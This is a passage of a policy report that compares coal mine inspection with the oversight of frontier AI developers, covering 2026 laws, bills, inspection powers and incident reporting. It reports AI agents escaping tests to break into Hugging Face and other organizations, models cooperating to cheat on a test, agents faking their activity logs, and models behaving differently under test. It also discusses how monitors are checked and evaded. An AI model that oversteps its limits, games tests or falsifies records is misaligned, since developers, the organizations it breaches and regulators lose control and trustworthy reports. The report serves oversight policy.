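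### What a subpoena adds

California can also investigate AI developers under older, more general laws. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30, 2026 and sued the company on November 16. The case concerns the attack on Hugging Face that July, which involved about 700 AI agents and lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

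If that is right, the investigation uncovered far more than the company had volunteered. But Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstruction. According to the complaint, quoted in CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026), the company answered the subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. No court has ruled on these claims yet. A mine inspector can go and look, but a subpoena relies on the company to search its own files and hand over what it finds.

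Bonta sued under California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. The Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit, the penalties would total $400,000. A court could count the violations differently, and Bonta also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations.

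### New York, Illinois and rules for auditors

New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53, and requires more detail in their safety frameworks. Kodama and Chen consider the two laws otherwise quite similar.

Of the three states' laws, Illinois's SB 315, from 2026, comes closest to making developers admit outsiders. A California State Senate page describes it as the first law in the country to require third-party safety auditors.

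California has started to regulate AI auditors. On September 9, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets criteria for designating independent organizations to verify AI systems, and AB 1405, which requires a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. After that date, only registered auditors may conduct audits covered by state law. OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because national and international standards were still developing and California would be adding a separate regime, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

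States have mostly passed AI laws that companies could accept. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of bills up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, found that modest bills based on existing industry practice became law, while the strictest failed.

### The European Union

The EU's safety rules cover any company that has used at least 10^25 operations to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. This threshold is a tenth of California's. A code of practice explains how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its chapter on safety and security. Meta declined, so it must show that it complies in some other way, and it may face more requests for information and model access.

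The European Commission has the strongest powers already in force. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could owe up to €300 million.

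Under the code, developers should also bring in independent evaluators for a new model unless it is about as safe as an earlier one, or safer. The code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days of access before release. Where security allows, they may see the model's internal activity and chain of thought, and test a version with most of its safeguards removed. This access is deeper than an ordinary customer's, but the developer arranges it in advance, so it resembles MSHA's announced technical inspections more than its surprise visits.

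The deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm:

| Incident under the EU code | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Someone dies | 10 days |
| Grave damage to people's health or basic rights, to property or to the environment | 15 days |

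A report that arrives ten days after a death is too late for a rescue but can still help an investigation. The code also requires a follow-up every four weeks until the company resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The report must identify the cause and the corrective measures, as a mine operator's own accident investigation must.

The EU AI Act may leave a gap at the research stage, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The models that attacked Hugging Face were experimental and undergoing tests. Mine law has no such gap, because inspectors enter mines while people are working there, regardless of whether the coal is on sale.

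Developers that sign the code promise not to retaliate against employees who report serious risks to the authorities, and must remind staff of this policy every year. Since August, employees with contracts under EU law have also had enforceable protection under the EU's Whistleblowing Directive. They can write to the AI Office through an online tool.

### Federal reviews without a statute

In early June 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order creating voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. Developers were already working with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing center, to evaluate models before release, according to OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework*.

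These reviews may be less voluntary than they sound. In August, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) wrote that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". ARI campaigns for regulation, and it made this claim only briefly, in a policy paper. If the claim is accurate, the federal government can already stop a release in practice, but developers don't know what test they have to pass, whereas the Mine Act at least defines an imminent danger.

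### Federal bills that are not law

The most developed federal proposal began as the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on June 4. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that on July 23 they introduced the draft's rules on frontier AI as a separate bill, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act.

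The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish transparency reports and undergo independent audits, and evaluators would have to meet standards and hold licenses. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the June draft includes penalties of up to $1 million a day. A month-long violation could therefore cost about 30 times the maximum for a single violation of SB 53.

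Andrew Freedman, the head of the organization Fathom, supports the bill because he thinks AI changes too quickly for fixed rules. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, he favored a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world results. Critics of the draft focused on preemption, the power of a federal law to override state laws. Brad Carson, ARI's president, warned that it would prevent states from going beyond the federal minimum. The sponsors appear to have conceded this point. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in Transformer, reports that Trahan's revised version would leave stronger state laws in place and let the government block dangerous models, but would set no binding federal safety standards.

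The same article describes Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Requiring approval puts the burden of proof on the company, which helps if a dangerous model would be hard to recall, but it could delay safe models while officials decide. Approval for release would also have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face attack, which happened during testing.

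The SAFE AI Act is at an earlier stage. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on November 19 and were still asking for comments. The outline proposes safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency authority to stop a model that poses "a serious and immediate danger", according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Transformer reports that the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies, which makes it the federal proposal closest to continuous supervision. Jacobs argues that "no industry gets to police itself". States could still adopt stronger rules. One weakness is that most of the measures would take 18 months to start.

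Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published on October 16. The draft requires outside evaluators but lets them certify themselves. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) cites a warning from Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI that such auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Mine operators can't choose their inspectors, because MSHA sends its own.

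Anthropic's draft would also make stopping a model difficult. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't also tell the court to consider the harm from not blocking it. Under mine law, by contrast, miners leave first and the operator contests the order later.

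The best argument for going to court first is that it protects companies from arbitrary officials, a reasonable worry if the administration is blocking releases on criteria it won't specify. Hashim also credits the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment, and AI that automates AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic promised to revise the preemption language.

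### California's new bills, also not law

California lawmakers introduced a package of AI bills on December 7, 2026. One of them, the Assure Act, would place outside auditors inside AI companies and let state officials halt the training of a model in an emergency (AIAIAI.FYI, *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms*, 2026, summarizing a Wall Street Journal report). It would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models (Washenko, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, 2026), which could close the gap at the research stage.

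State Senator Jerry McNerney has a bill that may be the same one. It would require outside evaluators to provide continuous human oversight of AI development, according to The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026). Another McNerney bill would temporarily pause work on AI that improves itself.

Senator Josh Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act would give the state more detailed powers over research. It would limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving developers could devote to self-improving AI. Developers would report monthly on how they use their computing power, and an independent party would verify the reports. If the state found that AI was advancing fast enough to threaten security or human control, the emergency office could restrict the use of AI to automate AI research, or could delay a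 developer's internal use of a new model.

Bonta supports Becker's bill as a way to address the problems behind the OpenAI lawsuit. Opponents will probably repeat the Business Software Alliance's complaint about separate rules for California. They could also cite Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047, in which he objected that the bill based strict standards on a model's size without properly considering whether the model was used in a high-risk setting.

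### No equivalent of the quarterly mine inspection

SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's rules don't require complete, unannounced inspections at a fixed frequency, and public accounts of the Illinois law and the bills don't mention any. The bills may contain details that these accounts leave out, but their sponsors would probably have publicized such an unusual requirement.

Some of these laws and bills include only one part of the mine inspector's routine. SB 53 normally requires risk summaries every three months, but the company writes them. The Commission can evaluate a model, but no law sets how often it must do so. The SAFE AI Act and the Assure Act would place outsiders inside the company, where they could see much more than a visitor could, without relying on surprise visits. Lawmakers who want closer oversight of AI developers have therefore moved toward continuous supervision rather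 than the coal mine model.

The table compares the Mine Act with the AI laws and bills. A dash means that public accounts give no details.

| Law or bill | Who may look | What the company must report | Who may order a stop | Who has protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mine Act** (in force) | MSHA, in complete surprise inspections two or four times a year | Accidents, within 15 minutes | An MSHA inspector, on the spot | Miners who complain about safety |
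| **SB 53**, California (in force) | Nobody has a right of entry | Incidents, within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk | Nobody | Risk staff, and employees who report violations |
| **RAISE Act**, New York (from January 2027) | — | Incidents, within 72 hours | — | — |
| **SB 315**, Illinois (enacted) | Third-party auditors | — | — | — |
| **AI Act and code**, EU (in force) | The Commission, and outside evaluators | Incidents, within 2 to 15 days | The Commission, by restricting market access | Employees who report to authorities |
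| **FRONTIER Act** (not law) | Licensed independent evaluators | Transparency reports | The federal government | Whistleblowers, in the June draft |
| **MONITOR Act** (not law) | Federal evaluators | — | The federal government, by refusing approval | — |
| **SAFE AI Act** (not law) | Government evaluators inside the company | Incidents, deadline not announced | The federal government, in an emergency | — |
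| **Anthropic's draft** (not law) | Self-certified evaluators | — | A federal court | — |
| **Assure Act**, California (not law) | Outside auditors inside the company | — | State officials, in an emergency | — |
| **Keeping Human Control of AI Act**, California (not law) | Independent verifiers of reports | Use of computing power, monthly | The state emergency office, by limiting research or delaying internal use | — |

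## Whether surprise inspections would work at an AI developer

No law requires surprise inspections of AI developers, so the fourth premise depends on whether a government could introduce them and what the inspectors would find. Mine inspectors rely on six conditions that mines meet almost automatically: a fixed workplace, visible hazards, written standards, evidence that changes slowly, recruits who know the trade, and a legal right to enter. AI developers only partly meet some of these conditions.

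### What mine inspectors can take for granted

A coal mine inspector can follow a map to every place where people work, and the operator can't move the mine before the inspector arrives. An AI developer's offices and data centers are also easy to find, but its staff may sit in one state and train a model in another. An inspector who walked through the data center would see racks of computers and learn almost nothing about the model. A right to enter the building would therefore be of little use unless inspectors could also log in to the developer's systems.

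Inspectors would also need to know when to come. Miners cut coal on most working days, while large training runs happen only occasionally. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies notify the government before they start one. A run is expensive and takes a lot of planning, so giving notice would add little work.

A trained inspector can see many of the hazards in a mine, such as missing roof bolts, and can detect methane with a meter. At an AI developer, an inspector could spot a former employee's account that still works, but the dangers in the model itself are much harder to see. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, call the nature of such dangers "murky and contested". They expect dangerous properties to arise, and to be hardest to detect, during training. They therefore want regulators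 to look at a company's activities as a whole, including how it handles secret algorithms and whether an insider could sabotage its safety systems. Inspectors could check such precautions on a visit, but they couldn't see whether the model was safe.

Mine safety standards address known causes of death, such as roof falls and explosions. None of the main risks from frontier AI has caused a disaster yet, so there are no investigation reports to base standards on. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, said in its comments on OpenAI's proposed federal framework that the framework's severe-risk evaluations and outside audits rely on methods that don't exist yet.

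*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a November proposal for federal oversight, contrasts AI with nuclear facilities, which fall into hazard categories, each with required safeguards. It proposes that federal agencies publish a similar scale for AI within six months. They could probably publish something by then, but they would still have to agree on how to measure the risk of losing control of a model.

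For now, inspectors could mostly check whether a company keeps the promises in its own safety framework. That would still be progress, because neither California nor New York had a clear way to verify this, as the law firm Akerman pointed out in June 2026. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits to check it.

Mines and AI developers differ most in how quickly staff can change the evidence an inspector would find. Miners who are warned of an inspection have time to hang a ventilation curtain but not to redesign the ventilation system. An employee of an AI developer could switch on a monitoring program, or remove a hundred names from an access list, while the inspector was still signing in at reception.

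However, a computer system can record every such change. If it immediately sends the records to storage that the company can't alter, an inspector who arrives at nine can see that someone switched on the monitor at 9:04 and that it had been off for three weeks. A mine has no such record of the previous night's airflow. The government would have to require these logs, because a company that designs its own can leave things out.

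Learning why a policy wouldn't transfer can be useful in itself. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) found this kind of lesson in a review of 43 works comparing AI with nuclear technology. Here, the difference between coal mines and AI developers suggests that an AI regulator should put less effort into surprise visits and more into getting records that the company can't change.

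MSHA can hire people who have worked in mines. Governments have few people who have trained frontier models, and Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a "dearth of technical expertise". Inspecting AI developers would not take many people by MSHA's standards. In 2014, the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 staff for each of the eight largest US bank holding companies. At 20 per company, inspecting ten AI developers would take 200 staff. In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Stein, Gandhi and colleagues give what they call a rough estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees to audit advanced AI.

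Paying each of the 200 inspectors $500,000 a year, far more than civil servants normally earn, would cost the government $100 million a year, or $10 million per developer. If the developers covered this through a fee, a company with $500 million in annual revenue would pay 2 percent of it, and the largest companies would pay a much smaller share. Paying for inspectors is therefore feasible, but recruiting them could take years.

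Mine inspectors have a legal right to enter mines without a warrant. Congress could give AI inspectors a right of entry, but courts might still require a warrant for each visit.

### Nine in the morning, during a training run

A hypothetical developer is three weeks into a two-month training run. It has promised in its safety framework that no more than 40 people can copy its models' weights, that a monitoring program watches its AI agents whenever they work on company systems, and that staff test every model for dangerous capabilities before anyone uses it internally. At nine in the morning, an inspector and two specialists arrive without warning. By law, they get read-only accounts for the company's records. The training run continues while they work.

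The inspectors first check the list of accounts with access to the model weights, because someone could shorten it quickly. The list contains 57 accounts, including six that belong to contractors who have left. The inspectors then check the records of large file transfers to see whether anyone has used those accounts to copy a model.

Next they test the monitoring program, much as a mine inspector tests a methane monitor. Without telling the staff who watch for alerts, they have an agent attempt 20 harmless actions that the company's rules forbid, such as opening a file unrelated to its task. All 20 set off an alert, so the monitor is clearly on. It could still be missing a lot. A monitor that misses 14 percent of forbidden actions has about a 5 percent chance of catching all 20:

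0.86^20 ≈ 0.05.

The 20 actions also represent only the kinds of misbehavior that the inspectors thought of.

To check the testing promise, the inspectors compare the models that employees and agents have used inside the company with the models that have complete test results. They find that engineers have been using an untested early version of the new model for nine days. This is probably the most useful finding of the morning, because the company has broken a promise and can't fix that within a few hours.

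An hour's warning would have affected these checks differently:

| Question | Can the inspectors answer it by noon? | What could the company do with an hour's warning? |
|---|---|---|
| Who can copy the weights? | Yes, from the access list | Remove names, though secure logs would show the change |
| Is the promised monitoring on? | Yes, by setting off test alerts | Switch it on, though secure logs would show that it had been off |
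| Did staff test every model used internally? | Yes, from usage records and test results | Very little without forging results |
| Are the promised tests good enough? | No | Nothing that would matter |
| How will the model behave in new situations? | No | Nothing that would matter |

Inspectors can't answer the last question by staying until midnight either. Further training could change the unfinished model, and models can behave differently when tested. A roof bolt that is sound today will usually hold tomorrow, but good behavior on a hundred tests is weak evidence of how a model will behave in a situation unlike any of them.

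In this example, surprise matters much less if the logs are reliable. Unannounced visits would still stop managers from rehearsing answers with their staff, and would let inspectors check whether the logs match what people are doing. But four eight-hour visits cover only 32 of the 8,760 hours in a year, or about 0.4 percent, and a training run continues overnight.

Findings would also go out of date quickly. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that changes to a model or the software around it can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. If findings stayed reliable for two weeks, four inspections a year would give the government current findings for only eight weeks of the year.

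### Alternatives to surprise visits

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes bank-style supervision. A law would prohibit certain activities, such as training a model above a computing threshold, unless the developer submitted to supervision. Supervisors could read internal documents, interview employees and observe meetings. They might start with informal advice, but could delay a release or, in an extreme case, revoke a license.

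Wills argues that detailed rules would soon be out of date, so officials should gather information and use their judgment. They would also learn about models that a company uses internally but hasn't announced. This approach suits AI better than mine inspection does, because officials can start work before anyone has written good technical standards.

However, so much discretion makes it easier for officials to come to serve the industry they oversee, a problem known as regulatory capture. Wills acknowledges that supervisors could become too deferential, especially if companies can offer them much higher salaries, and that they could use their powers arbitrarily. Capture would also be hard to detect, because a supervisor who accepts a company's excuse may just be using judgment, whereas a mine inspector who ignores missing roof bolts has plainly failed to do the job.

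Other proposals would put government staff inside the company. The SAFE AI Act would have them test models before internal or external use, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Representative Celeste Maloy, one of the act's sponsors, wants "an outside set of eyes" on the companies' work, the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs reported.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* calls for a dedicated team of federal examiners at each leading developer, with full access to its facilities and models. It notes that the Pentagon already stations staff in contractors' factories instead of waiting for a weapon to fail. Resident examiners could question a decision while the company was still making it, which a quarterly inspector usually can't do.

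Examiners would also work beside the same company employees every day and depend on them for help, so they might come to see problems the way the company does. The government could move examiners regularly between companies, but each team would then lose knowledge of its company, as happened at Upper Big Branch when MSHA managers changed jobs. Replacing a third of each team every year might be a reasonable compromise.

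The proposal would also keep examiners out of business decisions. This could cause arguments because some business decisions are also safety problems, such as shortening safety tests to release a model before a competitor does.

*Frontier AI Auditing* favors private auditors with deep access to confidential information, partly because governments may lack the expertise or speed. It describes four levels of assurance. At the first, the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the leading companies, they see more confidential material and examine the company more broadly. At the fourth, they could rule out serious deception by the company.

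The top two levels aren't feasible yet. This is a serious limitation, because one of the main reasons for a surprise inspection is to catch a company that is hiding something.

With private auditors, the main risk of capture comes from money. A company that chooses and pays its auditor can replace a strict one, and Stein and colleagues expect such auditors to be lenient in order to be hired again. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests disclosing financial ties, standardizing contracts and making people wait before moving between a developer and its auditor. A nonprofit would oversee the auditors under government-approved standards and could revoke their accreditation. These measures would help, but the incentive to be lenient remains as long as the company chooses the auditor. The government could remove that incentive by collecting a fee from each developer and assigning the auditor itself.

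These questions are becoming urgent. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's AI task force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts would also rely on independent organizations to do the checking.

After comparing audits in nine industries, including aviation and nuclear cybersecurity, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies do the most safety-critical model tests, especially those that require access to a model's internal workings. Private auditors under public oversight could check a company's management and security, and run tests that don't need such access. The comparison shows how other industries divide the work, but it doesn't measure which arrangement prevents more accidents. The proposed division still makes sense because it limits how many people see the most sensitive material.

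Government reviewers aren't necessarily independent. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* criticizes a plan for a federal working group designed jointly with the companies whose models it would review. The article also objects that reviewing a model isn't meaningful oversight if the review has no consequences.

A regulator could also have standing access to a developer's logs. The regulator's software could check every hour whether the developer's monitoring was on and who had accessed the model weights, and alert a person when something changed. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends automatic monitoring for things that change quickly, along with deeper reviews after a major release or serious incident.

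Officials who read logs remotely have fewer chances to become friendly with the staff. But if the company chooses what to record, it can influence what the officials see, just as coal operators could influence dust readings by putting the monitors in fresh air. Logs also wouldn't capture a conversation in which a manager tells a team to skip a test.

The strongest arrangement would probably be a dedicated government team that reads secure logs every day, interviews staff, and has the right to arrive unannounced. Surprise visits would then have the narrower purpose of checking that the logs are genuine.

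### Secrets, leaks and scarce experts

AI developers have valuable trade secrets, including their training methods, and an inspector who described one to a friend could save a competitor months of work. But *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that companies already show confidential information to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers. It suggests letting only a few members of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. AI could also summarize documents too sensitive to share directly. The public could get a shortened report, while the company's board and sometimes regulators got the full one.

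A leak of the weights would be worse than a leak of a trade secret, since the thief could run the model without the developer's safeguards. Wills warns that supervisors' access to company information could make them a target for hackers. In the morning inspection above, though, the inspectors needed to know only who could copy the weights. They could read that on a screen in the company's office, without taking a copy themselves. Their notes would still need protection, because a list of a developer's security weaknesses would be very useful to a thief.

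Surprise inspections create a security risk. If guards have to admit inspectors at once, a spy could get in with a forged badge. The guards should be able to confirm an inspector's identity by calling a government number they already have. The call would take a few minutes, but this delay would do little harm if secure logs recorded any changes made in the meantime.

The shortage of experts affects some tasks more than others. Many people outside the frontier developers can check access lists and file transfers, which is ordinary computer security work. Far fewer have the skills to design a test for whether a model would resist human control, but surprise matters least for that kind of test, so those experts could work by appointment.

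### Whether inspectors would need a warrant

In November 1982, five plainclothes police officers entered Joseph Burger's junkyard in Brooklyn and asked for his license and his records of the cars and parts he had acquired. He had neither. They inspected the yard under a New York law that didn't require a warrant, and found stolen vehicles and parts. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the search in *New York v. Burger* (1987).

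The Court reasoned that the owner of a business in a "closely regulated" industry can expect less privacy. The government may inspect such a business without a warrant under three conditions. It must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, and inspections without a warrant must be necessary for the regulation to work. The law must also substitute for a warrant by making owners aware that they are subject to inspection and by limiting when, where and what officials may inspect. The Court thought surprise was "crucial" at junkyards because stolen cars and parts often pass through them quickly.

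A later case made the exception look narrower. Los Angeles required hotels to keep guest records and show them to the police on demand, and an operator who refused could get six months in jail. In 2015 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the on-demand requirement by five votes to four in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel*, because operators had no chance to ask a neutral decision-maker to review a demand before they faced punishment.

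The city argued that hotels were closely regulated, but the Court replied that it had recognized only four such industries in 45 years: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. Hotels are not "intrinsically dangerous", although criminals can misuse them. The usual licenses, taxes and sanitary rules didn't make them closely regulated either, because by that standard almost any business would qualify. The Court cited a brief on this point from Google, now a frontier AI developer, which had helped to argue for a narrow exception. Little, in *An "opportunity for precompliance review" is constitutionally required*, also read the decision as restricting the exception.

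AI development would probably not count as closely regulated today. Developers don't need a license to train a model, and SB 53 dates only from 2025 and gives nobody a right of entry. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes the recent federal reviews of frontier models as a sudden shift away from a policy of reducing government intervention. Developers therefore have little reason to expect inspections.

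A strong new law could make AI development a "closely regulated" industry, which the government can sometimes inspect without a warrant. New York had added its inspection rule for junkyards only three years before the police searched the one in New York v. Burger, and the Court repeated its earlier remark that new industries such as nuclear power could qualify. But the Court also described automobile junkyards as a new branch of the junk trade, which New York had regulated for at least 140 years. AI development has no obvious connection to an older trade with a similar history of regulation.

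Licensing would help the government's case. The Court reasoned in an earlier decision that a gun dealer who accepts a federal license knows it comes with inspections. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement, or Wills's ban on unsupervised training, could put AI developers in a similar position.

Both sides would also argue about whether AI is intrinsically dangerous. A developer could compare a general-purpose model to a hotel, which is harmless unless somebody misuses it. The government could point to the Hugging Face attack, which no person ordered.

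Even if a court accepted that AI development was closely regulated, the inspections would have to pass the three tests. The government could easily show a substantial interest. It would have more trouble showing that inspectors needed to search without warrants, because secure logs would preserve much of the evidence while they applied for one. The Court rejected Los Angeles's argument that hotels would falsify their records if the police had to wait for a warrant.

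The law would also need to set a regular schedule and a defined scope for inspections, as mine law does. The Los Angeles rule didn't sufficiently limit which hotels the police could search or when, and supervisors with broad discretion over AI developers could face the same objection.

Lower courts are still working out where the exception applies. In 2024 the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sent a Kansas case back to the lower court to decide whether the business was closely regulated and, if so, whether inspections without a warrant were reasonable. States can also give businesses more protection. New York's highest court rejected the closely regulated exception under the state's constitution five years after the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the search of Burger's junkyard. A state inspector in New York might therefore need a warrant even where a federal inspector wouldn't.

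Standing access to logs could raise a separate constitutional problem. The Liberty Justice Center's brief in *Thompson v. Wilson* argues that requiring lobster boats to carry continuous GPS trackers violates the Fourth Amendment, and that even a closely regulated business may be entitled to have a search reviewed before it complies. If courts agreed, AI developers could make the same argument against a permanent feed of their logs.

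None of this would rule out surprise inspections, because officials can still get a warrant without telling the business. In the Los Angeles case, the Court added that officials can guard records while a challenge is pending if they reasonably suspect someone will alter them. At an AI developer, an order to preserve the logs could serve the same purpose. If every regular inspection required a warrant, MSHA would need tens of thousands a year, while inspectors visiting each of ten AI developers four times a year would need 40.

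## Whether AI incident reports could do what accident reports did for mines

Even frequent inspections would miss most of what happens at an AI developer, so a government would also need the company to report its own problems, as mine operators must. Mine accident reports are useful largely because of the rules that govern them. Operators report events from a fixed list, and each event has a known place and time. They also report the hours their miners worked, which lets MSHA calculate accident rates. MSHA can send an investigator to the scene, and it publishes much of what it learns. The AI incidents of 2026 are an early test of whether this approach could work for AI.

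### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026

Hugging Face itself first reported the attack on its systems, announcing on July 16 that an AI agent had broken in. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had done it during an internal test of their hacking ability. One of them was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. On July 28, OpenAI added that its models had also broken into four accounts on other services during the attack, and into a few more during other tests.

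OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, describes a review of 141,006 test runs. The review began on July 23, and Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which a Claude model had entered a real organization's systems. On July 27, Anthropic notified the three organizations and the outside firm that had supplied the test environment. It reached two of the organizations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

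Both companies described telling the public and affected organizations, but neither post mentions a report to a government.

On August 5, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, disclosed that more AI agents had escaped their tests (Constantin 2026, *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*). By late September, the known cases included a breach of an Australian government website and a leak of 53 images from ChatGPT users (Mills 2026, *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*). OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models.

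Regulators responded slowly. At a hearing on August 10, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The state's attorney general had to use older laws to investigate the attack.

In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU's AI Office had requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic. The office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to a summary of the article in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the replies on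 December 6 and that formal investigations could open that month. By then, more than four months had passed since OpenAI's disclosure, whereas MSHA must start any investigation of a mine accident within 24 hours.

### Why California's list missed the attack

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that California, New York and Illinois all require developers to report "critical safety incidents" and define them identically. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so only the category for deceptive models could apply. That category excludes tests designed to bring out deception and requires the behavior to show that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

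Arnold and Llerena think the attack arguably meets the condition about tests, because OpenAI was testing hacking skills and hadn't designed the test to provoke an attack on a real company. Whether the models deceived OpenAI is less clear, since they may simply have used every means available to finish the task. The condition about catastrophe is the hardest to meet. Better hacking skills make a model more dangerous, but so do most improvements in AI, and the attack did not come close to causing mass casualties.

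A mine manager deciding whether to report a roof fall has to check where the rock broke and whether it blocked anything. Under SB 53, a developer has to interpret what a model was doing and predict what it might lead to. A reporting rule shouldn't require those answers first, because an investigation is supposed to find them.

California also requires very little information when an incident does qualify. According to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, a report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Arnold and Llerena suggest other details a regulator would want to know, such as how secure the test environment was, how long the company took to detect the breach, and whether it had seen similar behavior before. Unlike mine law and the EU's code, California's law doesn't require the cause or the corrective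 measures.

### Finding out that something has happened

A mine accident happens at a particular place, and miners usually notice it within minutes, but an incident at an AI developer can go unnoticed for weeks or months. OpenAI's staff did not notice for weeks that models were working together to cheat on a test, according to The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026). Anthropic took about three months to find its earliest incident.

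A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident gives it a reason not to look. A mine operator can't gain time by not looking, because its deadline starts when it should have known about an accident, and it must examine the mine regularly. An AI law could require developers to review the records of every high-risk test within, say, a week. This seems feasible, since Anthropic found all three of its incidents within a day of starting to look.

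The most urgent call should probably go to the owner of the affected system instead of a regulator. After an AI agent breaks into a company's computers, the company needs to lock the agent out and change the passwords, which it can't do if nobody has told it about the break-in. Anthropic took three days to notify the affected organizations after identifying the incidents.

### What an investigator could examine

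When an accident happens at a mine, MSHA decides what to investigate, and the operator may not disturb the site. OpenAI, by contrast, set the limits itself when it let two research nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, examine what its agents had done. Their report, published in late August, covered only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI acknowledged having detected irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of its security failures or its response, according to Mission Local.

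The evidence may also be unreliable. METR's report found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which gives regulators another reason to require logs that neither the company nor its agents can alter.

In one respect, though, an AI incident is easier to investigate than a mine explosion, because investigators can copy the model, its instructions and its records, and rerun the same test many times. After the attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it. A law could require developers to preserve a model in this way until investigators had finished. Kodama and Chen note that the EU's code already requires developers to keep documents about an incident for at least five years.

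### The missing denominator

A count of incidents means little unless we know how much activity produced it. Anthropic and other companies do hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, according to Mills, so even rare misbehavior can produce many incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in September. Some involved tests in which the company was trying to make a model misbehave, others were failed attempts to get past a safeguard, and most had caused no known harm.

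Anthropic's July review is unusual because it gives the number of runs as well as the number of incidents. The three incidents occurred in six runs:

6 ÷ 141,006 × 100,000 = about 4.3 runs with unauthorized access per 100,000.

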